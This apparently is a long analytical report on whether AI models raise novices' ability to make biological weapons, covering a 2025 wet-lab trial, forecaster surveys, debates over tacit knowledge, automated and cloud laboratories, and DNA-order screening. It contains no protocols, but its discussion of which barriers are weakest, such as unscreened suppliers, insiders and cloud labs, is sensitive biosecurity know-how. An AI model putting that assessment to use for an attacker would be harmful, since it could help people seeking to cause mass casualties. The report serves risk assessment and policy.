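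Hong and colleagues had expected many more participants to finish. They predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would do so, and chose their sample size to detect that difference. Because so few did, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds of finishing.

METR points out that the trial was still informative because it measured what novices can do without AI, which people had argued about with little data.

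### What forecasters expected, and how they updated

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, whose median forecasts were 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%, and the virologists' were 30% and 40%. The virologists' knowledge of the laboratory work didn't help them predict how beginners would do, though 17 is a small sample.

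These forecasts were wrong about how many novices would succeed, but it is less certain that they were wrong about how much AI helps. Four of the 77 participants in the AI group succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the success rate, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high. The forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25. The trial doesn't rule this out, because its interval for that ratio extends up to 2.62.

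The institute also asked the forecasters for the probability that in 2028 humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, after learning the trial's results. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

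The forecasters thought a different result would matter more. If a repeat trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. If half of those with AI succeeded, it would be 1.3%. So they consider novices' laboratory skill relevant to the danger, but expect a fivefold gain in skill to raise the risk only about twofold.

The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and 11% in a repeat in 2030. They agreed much more than before, with half of the forecasts for 2026 between 6% and 7.5%. Some of that agreement may have come from seeing each other's answers, which doesn't make a forecast more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect.

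### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

The forecasters made those predictions before anyone had published a detailed check of the advice participants received. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published one for the DNA assembly task in November 2026. The task began with choosing which pieces of DNA to join and how to join them, which people could do entirely on a computer, and then moved to hands-on work.

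The original analysis seemed to show that almost everyone had got the first step right. In the AI group, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the correct pieces, but only 12 finished the task. This suggested that people struggled with the hands-on work.

But many of the 56 had requested other pieces along with the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their final attempt. They found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose attempt could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

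So the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%. The 41% may also be too high for the group as a whole, because people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the other 31 would have failed the hands-on part anyway.

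The models caused at least part of the problem. Hong and colleagues had already found that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and suggested unsuitable materials for this task. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right things. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

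This is good evidence that the need for tacit knowledge in laboratory work wasn't the only reason the trial didn't find an effect. Hands-on skill may still matter, since more than half of the people with a workable choice failed.

### Why better advice is not yet measured uplift

A rough calculation suggests what effect better advice might have. If a newer model had led all 60 people to a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the DNA task. That would be 32% of the AI group, about 1.75 times the internet group's 18%. If the 31 people who had originally chosen wrongly were only half as likely as the others to succeed at the lab work, the AI group's rate would be 24%, or 1.3 times the internet group's.

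Even the larger gain would be hard to detect. A trial with groups of the same size would have roughly an even chance of finding a significant difference between 32% and 18%.

Only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, so even if everyone had assembled the DNA correctly, no more than 18% could have finished all three core tasks. To raise that limit, better advice would also have to help people grow cells and produce the virus, or save them enough time on the DNA to make more attempts at the other two tasks.

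The benefit of a model's advice also depends on how people use it. Participants in a new trial would ask questions that nobody asked in 2025, misunderstand some of the answers and ignore others. Novices in the in silico trial often did worse than the models they consulted, which shows how much can get lost this way. Newer models could narrow that gap by asking for missing information or noticing a mistake in a photograph, but only a trial with people can measure by how much.

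METR says it isn't yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world. Users with more practice might gain more, but Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

No wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published by early December 2026. There also seems to be no published wet-lab trial of trained biologists, who may gain more from AI and need less help to become dangerous. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure.

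Repeating the 2025 trial at the same size with newer models might not settle much. If 6.6% of people finish the core tasks without AI, a trial would need about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Active Site notes that individual tasks and intermediate steps, where closer to half of the participants succeed, can reveal smaller effects, though they are weaker evidence of whether a novice could complete the whole sequence.

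## Hands-on laboratory skill as a barrier

In the 2025 laboratory trial, 29 people with AI had a workable plan for assembling DNA, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 17 of them still failed at the bench. Many sceptics would expect this. They say that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which no model can pass on, however good it becomes. In steps, the argument is:

1. Making a biological weapon takes practical skills that most people lack.
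2. Nobody can put those skills into words.
3. An AI model can give people only words.
4. So AI can't give people the skills.

The conclusion doesn't rule out uplift. A coach can't give a learner the balance needed to ride a bicycle, but may help the learner develop it sooner. Sceptics therefore also have to show that a model can't make practice more productive.

The meaning of "tacit" can also shift between the premises. Turner explains in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) that, on one common definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. That makes premise 2 true by definition, but premise 1 then means that a weapon takes skills nobody could ever describe, which is hard to show. If tacit knowledge is instead whatever laboratories don't usually write down, premise 1 is easy to accept, but premise 2 is false for much of that knowledge.

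### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) avoids some of this confusion with a classification that goes back to Harry Collins.

Weak tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, perhaps because it never seemed worth the trouble. For example, a scientist may know that one incubator runs hot in warm weather, and could pass this on with a note on the door.

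Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have to learn by doing, such as riding a bicycle or smoothly drawing up a tiny volume of liquid.

Communal tacit knowledge comes from people with different expertise working together, and no member has all of it. For example, the cooks in a busy restaurant know how to time their dishes around each other, so a rival with every recipe would still struggle to reproduce how the kitchen works.

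A story from physics shows how the first two kinds can mix. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, tells it in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported such high measurements of sapphire quality that Western scientists suspected them of lying. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. Western laboratories used animal grease, but after the Soviet Union broke up, a visiting physicist showed British colleagues that he ran the thread behind his ear or under his nose to pick up skin oil. He could have explained the skin oil in one sentence, but his colleagues still needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the demonstration also encouraged them to persist by showing that the result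 was possible.

### Weapons programmes before AI

The strongest evidence for the barrier comes from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's historical research. For her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied archives on state and terrorist programmes.

One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases is close to an experiment on whether written instructions are enough. A Soviet institute designed a weapon and sent a production site in Kazakhstan 400 pages of documents and a sample of the organism. The staff there tried for two years and failed, which *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* attributes to gaps in knowledge that the documents couldn't fill. The designers then came to work alongside them, and production succeeded after three more years spent adapting the process to local equipment, expertise and conditions.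 The finished weapon differed from the original.

Most of the five-year delay came after people with the missing knowledge had arrived. Trial and error took up the last three years, and a model could have shortened them only if it were good at diagnosing failures. The first two years don't settle whether the missing knowledge could be put into words. The staff couldn't ask questions of 400 pages of paper, but they could ask the designers, who could also demonstrate techniques. If the staff mainly needed answers, a model might have supplied some.

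Even leading scientists learned slowly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how top virologists at a new Soviet institute needed about five years to learn weapons work, although experienced weapons scientists trained them. Veterans of the American programme, which started from nothing, told her they had needed about two decades.

In a similar story from civilian biology, a Belgian researcher spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one manual technique. He could do it there but not at home, possibly because the water was different. His teachers apparently weren't certain of the cause, so the case is better evidence that biology is unpredictable than that experts know things they can't put into words.

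Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sprayed what it believed was a biological weapon from a rooftop and harmed no one. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on the website Second Thoughts, Olvera notes that the cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. She thinks the team failed because it had no experience of the specific steps. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the people on the project had almost no relevant expertise in biology, in which case ordinary ignorance explains much of the failure. Olvera also lists several mistakes that a specialist could have pointed out in a sentence, which would make them failures of weak tacit knowledge, the kind that a model is most likely to have. A reader with laboratory experience, commenting under the essay, called the attempt a case of "freakish incompetence" that might not happen again.

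Poor organisation also held these programmes back. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in an article also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that covert programmes suffer most, because secrecy limits how knowledge spreads. Such programmes also tend to promote loyal people over competent ones. South Africa's, for example, at one point put a dentist in charge of a facility. An ISSF roundtable on the book describes how rigid planning and political interference led Soviet staff to fake results. These problems make it hard to say how much of the failure was due to a lack of skill. A person working alone would avoid some of them but would have no team to learn from.

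The history of these programmes shows that money, documents and trained scientists were often not enough. It can't test premise 3, because none of the programmes had AI. It also doesn't give a reliable failure rate for small groups today, because there were few programmes and the largest were trying to supply armies.

Sceptics can also point to a history of failed predictions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that since the 1980s, people have predicted that each new biological technology would let untrained people make weapons. Jefferson and colleagues made a similar case in 2014, comparing biology to aeronautics, where standard parts have not enabled ordinary people to build and fly airliners. This record is a good reason to distrust predictions based on a new tool alone. But most of those earlier technologies made materials or procedures easier to obtain, whereas a model that answers questions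 about a failed experiment does something closer to what the Soviet designers did when they visited Kazakhstan.

### Can anyone put the skill into words?

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, December 2025) rejects premise 2. It argues that "tacit knowledge" is a label for many separate abilities, and that a model can describe what each one requires. To support this, Brent and McKelvey asked three models from 2024 to guide them through producing a virus, and judged the guidance accurate.

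Those conversations show that much of the relevant information exists in words, but not that a novice could get it from a model or use it, because nobody carried out the instructions as part of the test. In the laboratory trial, stronger models from 2025 often gave novices bad advice about DNA, perhaps partly because novices asked worse questions than specialists would.

In her Georgetown article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people without basic training can't tell whether a model's advice is right, and that even perfect instructions don't give them the skill to follow those instructions. The first problem should shrink as models make fewer mistakes.

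Her objection to narrow definitions of tacit knowledge is harder to answer. She writes that analysts who think AI can overcome the barrier tend to treat tacit knowledge as tips that experts could state if asked. Some personal knowledge is unconscious, so an expert may not know that a particular movement matters. Members of a team can be just as unaware of the habits they share. Brent and McKelvey's list can include only abilities that somebody has noticed, and a model trained on text is unlikely to have learned the rest.

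Still, people often acquire unconscious skills through practice, without anyone describing them. Brent and McKelvey argue that this doesn't require formal training, citing Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist behind the 2011 attacks. According to Turner's account of their paper, Breivik relied on online sources to build a bomb and repeatedly solved problems that his instructions didn't cover. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

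The case refutes the idea that a difficult technical project always requires a mentor, but it is weaker evidence about biology. Chemicals can be dangerous and hard to work with, but they don't die or evolve, and a stray microbe can't multiply and take over the batch. Brent and McKelvey also chose someone who had succeeded, and people who try and give up leave fewer records. Breivik also had no AI. If a determined person can learn enough from the internet, tacit knowledge is a weak barrier, but AI may not help much either.

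### How long the skills take to learn

Jia and colleagues attack premise 1. They accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire but deny that the simplest route to misuse requires it. They say that critics combine easy skills and hard ones into a single barrier, which then looks higher than it is. Their estimates are as follows:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring out small volumes of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
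| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Both sides give similar figures for how long the simplest skills take to learn. Jefferson and colleagues, who argued that laboratory work is hard, quote a group of amateur biologists in Manchester whose more experienced members said they took weeks to learn to use a pipette properly. The two sides disagree about whether a few weeks of practice would stop anyone. It would probably put off people who are merely curious, but not someone prepared to spend a year on an attack.

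Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives much longer times, citing research in which people needed several months to a year of working side by side to pick up skills that nobody could put into words. In her examples, scientists were learning specialised techniques, which belong near the bottom of the table, so both sets of figures may be right.

Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are common. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, a contest to engineer living things. But most of these people had teachers. Jefferson and colleagues report that iGEM teams usually get a lot of help from senior academics, and that students with biological training tend to do most of the bench work. One student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't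 enough time to learn the basics. The figures are therefore better evidence that people can learn basic skills in "days with supervision" than that they can learn them in "weeks without".

Trials with novices are a better test. In the earlier pilot, staff helped anyone who got stuck, and seven of the ten participants completed a three-day procedure within two attempts. Jia and colleagues would predict roughly this result for supervised beginners.

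The 2025 trial gave its 153 participants no instructions and 160 hours in the laboratory, equivalent to only four weeks of full-time work. Most learned to handle small volumes of liquid, but only nine completed all three core tasks.

The high success rate with liquids and the low rate for the whole sequence both fit the table. But almost any result from an eight-week trial would fit an estimate of "weeks to months". A six-month trial would test the estimate much better. If most people still couldn't complete the sequence by then, Jia and colleagues would have underestimated the barrier.

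Five of the nine participants who finished had only the internet. The nine make up 5.9% of all participants, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 11%, so a small minority of beginners can learn enough by themselves, in an equipped laboratory, to complete a harmless version of the work. This is evidence against the view that beginners can't learn such skills without a mentor.

If the table is right, AI can save only a limited amount of time on manual techniques. Supervision cuts the time needed to learn one from weeks to days, so a model as good as a human supervisor would save a few weeks. A model with expert judgement could save far more, because a person needs years to acquire that judgement.

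### What a model can see

Premise 3 is out of date as worded, since models can now interpret photographs and some can follow live video. Before chatbots arrived, Revill and Jefferson argued that information technology had already partly eroded tacit knowledge. Online videos already show how an expert's hands move, and participants in the 2025 trial rated YouTube above any single model. AI could add feedback on the learner's own work.

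The host of the podcast, which George Mason University (2024) publicised that January, asked about a similar idea, a device that could scan a dish and show a beginner whether the cells were healthy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could capture such tacit knowledge and said a human would always have to be somewhere in the process.

About a year later, models were outscoring most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned that this could turn amateurs into capable threats, because few people previously had the access needed to learn such skills. Harvard's Belfer Center also says that models can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge". The scores show that models can make at least some of the judgements that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought would need a person.

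But the test's designers had already chosen what to photograph and what to ask. A beginner has to notice that something looks odd before showing it to a model, and, as METR reported, many people in the laboratory trial never sent a picture. Some things don't show up in pictures, such as Olvera's examples of the faint smell of a contaminated culture and the right thumb pressure on a pipette. Still, she writes that none of these difficulties is permanent, and even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expected machines to take over much of this skill eventually.

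### Tacit skill in software

Hacking and programming also depend on tacit knowledge. In Becker and colleagues' trial, AI slowed programmers down, probably in part because it lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of their own projects. In hacking, models in late 2025 lacked the judgement to choose what to try when a path was blocked, but a year later newer models showed it on AISI's hardened network. Jia and colleagues say this kind of judgement takes years to learn in biology.

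This happened without anyone having to put a skilled hacker's intuition into words. In software, models can learn by trial and error, much as a person learns by practising. So AI may still acquire a skill even if premise 2 is true of it.

The agent that solved RAND's hacking challenges did the work itself, so this reversal is not evidence that a model can teach a beginner a difficult skill through conversation.

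Software also leaves a better record for models to learn from than laboratory work does. A failed program often produces an error message, and a project's history shows who changed what and sometimes why, whereas a failed experiment may leave only a cloudy tube. The podcast's host suggested that scientists' online notebooks could fill some of this gap, since they contain more daily detail than published papers.

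AI models' biological judgement seems to lag behind their judgement in software. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models beat human experts most clearly on well-documented tasks centred on code, and were closer to the experts' level on tasks that needed biological creativity. The low scores in Reilly and colleagues' test of laboratory decisions fit this pattern.

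If that judgement improves as it did in hacking, a model could supply the judgement that takes years to acquire, while its user practised the manual skills, which take weeks. This is a more plausible way around the barrier than a model teaching a beginner everything an expert knows. It would still depend on beginners describing their results well enough for the model to diagnose them. The 2025 trial was a poor test of this division of labour because its models were so often wrong. An automated laboratory could also take over much of the manual work, although in the example that Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, people still had to build, stock and repair the equipment.

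## Slow experiments, materials and automated laboratories

Someone who has learned the skills still has to wait for cells to grow, pay for experiments that fail, and get equipment and materials. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes biological engineering as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results. AI tools can propose thousands of candidate molecules in days, which would probably take researchers years, but a molecule designed on a computer still has to be made. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

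### What a bottleneck does to uplift

Suppose that a laboratory task has two stages. People first need the right information, and then they have to do the bench work. Without AI, 30% of them get the information right and 20% can manage the bench work. If the stages are independent, meaning that people who succeed at one are no more or less likely to succeed at the other, the share who finish is

0.30 × 0.20 = 6%.

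Now suppose a model raises the first figure to 90% but doesn't help at the bench. The share of people who finish triples to 0.90 × 0.20 = 18%, even though the bench work would limit it to 20% with perfect information.

Sceptics can point to the cap and people who worry about AI can point to the tripling, and neither group has the arithmetic wrong. The most that better information can multiply success by is

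1 ÷ (share of people who already have the right information),

which is 3.3 here, however hard the bench work is. Suppose there is also a third stage that AI can't help with, such as getting materials that only one person in ten can obtain. The share who finish then goes from 0.6% to 1.8%, which is still a tripling. Out of a thousand people who tried, AI would add 12 successes instead of 120. Physical bottlenecks can therefore make success much rarer without making AI's help any smaller in proportion.

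The tripling in the example depends heavily on the stages being independent:

| Who finds the information without AI? | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with and without bench skills equally often | 6% | 18% |
| Everyone who can do the bench work, and some others | 20% | 20% |
| Only people who can't do the bench work | 0% | 10% to 20% |

AI is useless in the middle row, because the people it informs fail anyway. In the last row, nobody succeeds without it. The 2025 laboratory trial was probably between the first two rows, since the same few able people tended to succeed at several tasks. Skilled technicians who lack specialist knowledge are closer to the last row, which is one reason to run trials with trained people.

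The example also assumes that the model has no effect on bench work. About 27% of people would finish if the model's help in diagnosing failures raised the success rate at that stage from 20% to 30%.

### Waiting and failed attempts

Biology experiments often have to wait for living things to grow, a delay that has only a weak equivalent in software. A hacking agent may need hours to finish a task, but much of that time is the model's own work, so a faster model shortens it. In a laboratory, the model's work already takes up only a small share of the time. When OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in 2025, each batch had to incubate for about 20 hours. The model took about an hour to analyse the results and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Eliminating that hour would have shortened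 the cycle by less than 5%.

Slow experiments delay everyone, but a better model can also save more time on them by reducing the number of attempts needed. Suppose a procedure takes a week and a beginner needs ten attempts to get it right. Advice that halves the number of attempts saves five weeks. The same improvement on a ten-minute computing task saves 50 minutes.

It isn't clear that current models give good advice when each experiment takes months. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) tested this with simulated greenhouses, giving an agent one year to find the best way to run them. On 48 sites, three low-cost models ended up near a grower's standard settings and did clearly worse than a conventional statistical method that started from those settings. The models planted in two batches, so nothing they measured during a season affected what they planted. When Feng had other methods reanalyse the models'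 data, the recommendations did not get significantly better, which suggests the models chose uninformative experiments. Stronger models might do better, and a greenhouse is not a wet lab, but the test isolates a skill that quick benchmarks hardly measure.

A failed attempt wastes little in most software work, as RAND's hacking retest showed. A clumsy intrusion can alert the defenders, but most of the hacking tests that models have passed did not penalise them for that. A failed laboratory experiment uses up materials as well as time.

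The 20% cap in the two-stage example applies to a single attempt, so repeated attempts raise it. Someone who made three independent attempts at the whole task would succeed at least once 17% of the time without AI and 45% with it. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, since a person with poor technique tends to fail in the same way again. Better models help when they catch a mistake before anyone spends a week on it, but they can't help much with a failure caused by a contaminated sample or an unlucky batch of cells.

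### Equipment and materials

Anyone can rent computing power, the software counterpart of laboratory equipment, by the hour. A better model can help someone choose and set up a laboratory machine, but it can't supply one. Automation doesn't necessarily make equipment more accessible either. The National Academies found that automated facilities usually serve one kind of work, are expensive to build and need a lot of human input.

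Passwords and restricted accounts are the closest counterpart in hacking to controlled materials in biology. Getting past them is part of the hacking task, and agents have become good at it. But a supplier of biological materials has to decide whether to ship a physical product, and a more capable model doesn't directly change that decision.

The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* says that US rules on screening synthetic DNA orders improve checks in federally funded research but don't bind every private supplier. It proposes mandatory screening and customer checks for nearly all orders. It also proposes licensing sensitive equipment, so that buyers would need approval before a purchase and the government would track later transfers.

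In February 2026, two US senators introduced a bill that would make DNA suppliers screen orders and verify customers' identities. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), calls the bill the most significant policy development of the period it covers. NTI also reports analysts' concern that screening against lists of known sequences may not be enough as AI design tools improve. This is one way better AI could weaken a control on materials, but it involves specialised design tools and expert users more than chatbots and novices.

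The Belfer Center concludes that physical bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening". It counts laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment, DNA suppliers and experimental testing as remaining barriers. It attributes the weakening partly to insiders, compromised supply chains, suppliers that don't screen their orders, and open models that lack companies' safeguards.

This is a judgement, as no one has measured how much or how quickly the barriers have weakened. Most of the reasons for it are weaknesses in how people control access, which would exist even if models stopped improving, and governments could fix some of them by law. The history of models overcoming early failures helps little in predicting whether an unscreened supplier will still be unscreened in two years, though it is more relevant to whether machines can take over the bench work.

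### Laboratories that run experiments themselves

The clearest reversal in hacking came when an agent replaced the person who had been consulting a chatbot. The counterpart in biology is a laboratory where a model plans the experiments and machines carry them out. In the two-stage example, such a laboratory could raise the 20% itself. In 2025 the National Academies called fully "self-driving" laboratories a "future capability" with significant challenges. Several groups have since built laboratories that automate part of this process.

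OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to improve a standard, harmless procedure for copying DNA in bacteria, and scientists carried them out and uploaded the results. After several rounds, the procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting DNA.

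Two changes produced the gain. A new combination of ingredients improved the yield 2.6-fold by itself. A simple change in how to handle the cells improved it 36-fold, but biologists usually avoid this change because they consider the cells fragile. So a model with no hands-on laboratory experience can sometimes suggest better technique, although a person still had to try it.

The project did not measure uplift, because no group of biologists tried to improve the same procedure without GPT-5. It also shows that a single laboratory test can easily mislead. OpenAI tested each idea once in the first screen, and when scientists repeated the eight best reactions, many did less well than before. An experiment that looks like the best of 44 is probably good, but chance probably also improved its result.

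Scientists also had a robot carry out one of GPT-5's early procedures. It improved on the standard procedure 2.13-fold when the robot ran it and 2.39-fold when people did. But with either procedure, the robot got only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. The low yield hardly matters for comparing the two procedures, since the robot ranked them correctly, but it would matter a great deal to someone who needed the product.

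OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a more automated project with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs robotic laboratories. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a fluorescent protein, robots in Boston prepared and measured them, and the results went back to the model. Over six rounds, the cost of the protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the lowest published figure of $698. The system tested tens of thousands of mixtures, far more than a human team could have tested by hand in that time.

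People did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report that staff prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also had to make the measurements more consistent. In early plates, identical mixtures gave results that varied by more than 40%. Staff changed how they prepared several ingredients, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Averaging over repeats reduces random error only with the square root of their number, so this improvement was worth about as much as running

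(40 ÷ 17)² ≈ 5.5

times as many copies of each mixture.

Midway through, staff also switched to a better DNA template and improved the cell extract that the reactions depend on. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped in the next round, but nobody can say how much of that came from the model. The 40% figure also comes from tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes, because the reactions made much less protein in the robots' plates.

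The six rounds took six months. Incubation and analysis take about 21 hours per round, so six rounds would take less than a week if everything else were instant. Most of the remaining time presumably went on running hundreds of plates, obtaining ingredients and fixing problems. Better models might reduce some of that work, but much of it is ordinary logistics. For example, staff could not buy most of the enzymes that GPT-5 suggested, so those ideas went untested.

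People sometimes had to correct the model's designs. When GPT-5 got access to new ingredients, it included so many that one design called for a negative amount of water. Ginkgo's technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiments at a slightly larger volume.

AutoDNA, which scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in Nature in 2026, takes a request in ordinary language, plans an experiment and coordinates the instruments. In demonstrations, it improved a method for making DNA, stored a digital message in DNA and read the message back. Turner explains that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, fixed a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals.

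Google Research announced a similar system in October 2026 in *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*. Its software keeps a virtual copy of the workbench, including how much liquid each container holds, and checks a plan for collisions and other errors before the robot moves. In one search, the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that it did not recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, notes that Google calls this a research prototype and that scientists still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot.

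All four projects succeeded at real experiments, so models are no longer limited to acting inside a computer. But their designers mostly chose work that avoided the slowest parts of biology. OpenAI picked its DNA procedure partly because each cycle took only a day or two. The Ginkgo project made protein without living cells, so nobody had to wait for cells to grow. None of the four carried out a long sequence of different tasks like the one novices attempted in 2025.

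### Reading results and choosing what to do next

A laboratory can run without people only if an AI model can tell what happened in the last experiment. BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that OpenAI published in November 2026, tests this ability. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%, when both had extra time to reason.

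The newer model lost about 40% fewer points than the older one, a large improvement between two models released in the same year. But OpenAI said that higher scores did not mean models could make reliable judgements in a laboratory. The models still had trouble with images, checking control samples and using the context of an experiment.

Two of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would have had very different consequences. When counting bacterial colonies on a plate, it missed some and counted some empty spots, and its total was about 12% too high. Scientists can often tolerate an error of that size. In another task, it correctly saw two different patterns in a test result but matched them to the wrong samples, so it selected the wrong colony. Anyone who followed that advice would have done all the later work on the wrong material, perhaps without finding out for weeks.

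Reilly and colleagues used decisions from real laboratory records and found that choosing the next experiment is harder than interpreting the results of the last one. GPT-6 Astra typically took five minutes per decision and Claude Opus 5.5 took 35, but their scores were almost the same, so a lack of thinking time doesn't seem to have limited them.

AISLE, a larger test that researchers from 13 laboratories released two days after BioBasicsBench, connected seven models to two automated chemistry laboratories. Across 4,079 experiments, the models proposed mixtures, received measurements and tried again, usually for up to 12 rounds. In a task with four ingredients, they hit the strict target in 3 of 54 runs in Sydney and in 15 runs of the matching task in Singapore. With eight ingredients, they never hit the strict target in 54 runs.

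The same models did far better in simulation, where GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on optimisation, compared with 16.46 in real experiments. Noisy measurements may explain some of that gap, because they can make a strict target hard to hit even with good decisions. But the models also handled surprises badly. In 20 runs, a pipetting error appeared partway through without warning, and the models got back to the target in 12. Claude noticed that an earlier mixture now gave a different result, but kept combining measurements from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. Kimi attributed the difference to noise and never recovered. Gemini, which had been the best at finding mixtures, did not recover in any of its three runs.

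DeepTech深科技 reports GPT-6 Astra's score only for the simulated tasks (96.53 on optimisation), so the poor results on real equipment may already be out of date. Those results are still a reason for caution about simulated tests of laboratory work, such as the multi-week workflow that OpenAI set GPT-6.2 Astra. Turner quotes OpenAI as saying that the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility and that the company had not yet decided what result would be worrying.

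AISLE's designers chose chemistry that was cheap, quick and easy to repeat, and models still struggled with it. Living cells would add longer waits and more variation. Hacking agents largely overcame similar weaknesses within a year, but models seem likely to improve more slowly at laboratory work because they get much less practice at it.

### Who can use an automated laboratory

The most accessible automated laboratories are cloud laboratories, which run experiments that customers submit over the internet. Ginkgo opened one on March 2, 2026. According to Scientific American, researchers anywhere can use it for as little as $39 a run, so price alone would not keep many people out.

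The range of work a cloud laboratory can do is a stronger limit. The experts NTI interviewed called cloud laboratories largely "monomodular", meaning that they can automate particular procedures but can't switch flexibly between tasks as a person does. Someone who wanted to complete a long and varied project would have to move materials between services or do part of the work elsewhere, and so would still need skill and equipment. The provider can also see what a customer has asked for and refuse to do it, which someone working in a private laboratory doesn't have to worry about.

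That protection depends on the provider checking. AutoDNA simulates its instructions before running them, which catches mistakes such as measuring a sample that isn't there but doesn't catch dangerous requests. In a commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou argues that laboratories should also screen proposed experiments for misuse. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, agreed that it would need a dedicated security plan, with explicit human authorisation and a way to pause experiments. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, worried that the people who set up such a system would not be able to keep track of it.

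Building a private automated laboratory avoids the provider but requires money, space and people who can keep the machines working. Cheaper software helps only a little. Google based its system on an open-source framework for controlling robots, but the robots still cost money and someone had to supervise them. For now, people who already work in well-equipped institutions are best placed to benefit, which makes insiders more of a concern than lone amateurs. The Belfer Center gives insiders as one reason it thinks the barriers are weakening.

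Access to automated laboratories may widen. The US Department of Energy is paying for a laboratory with 97 robots, which should open by 2030. NTI expects that laboratories where models design, test and retrain in a continuous cycle will emerge within two to five years, and says these may remove the need for expertise at the bench. This forecast comes from expert interviews, and the machines would have to become much more flexible to fulfil it. Turner recommends testing what people can do with a complete automated laboratory, including whether its screening stops a prohibited experiment before it starts. Such a test would measure the physical barrier and the controls on access together, which neither a benchmark nor a trial in a fully stocked laboratory can do.
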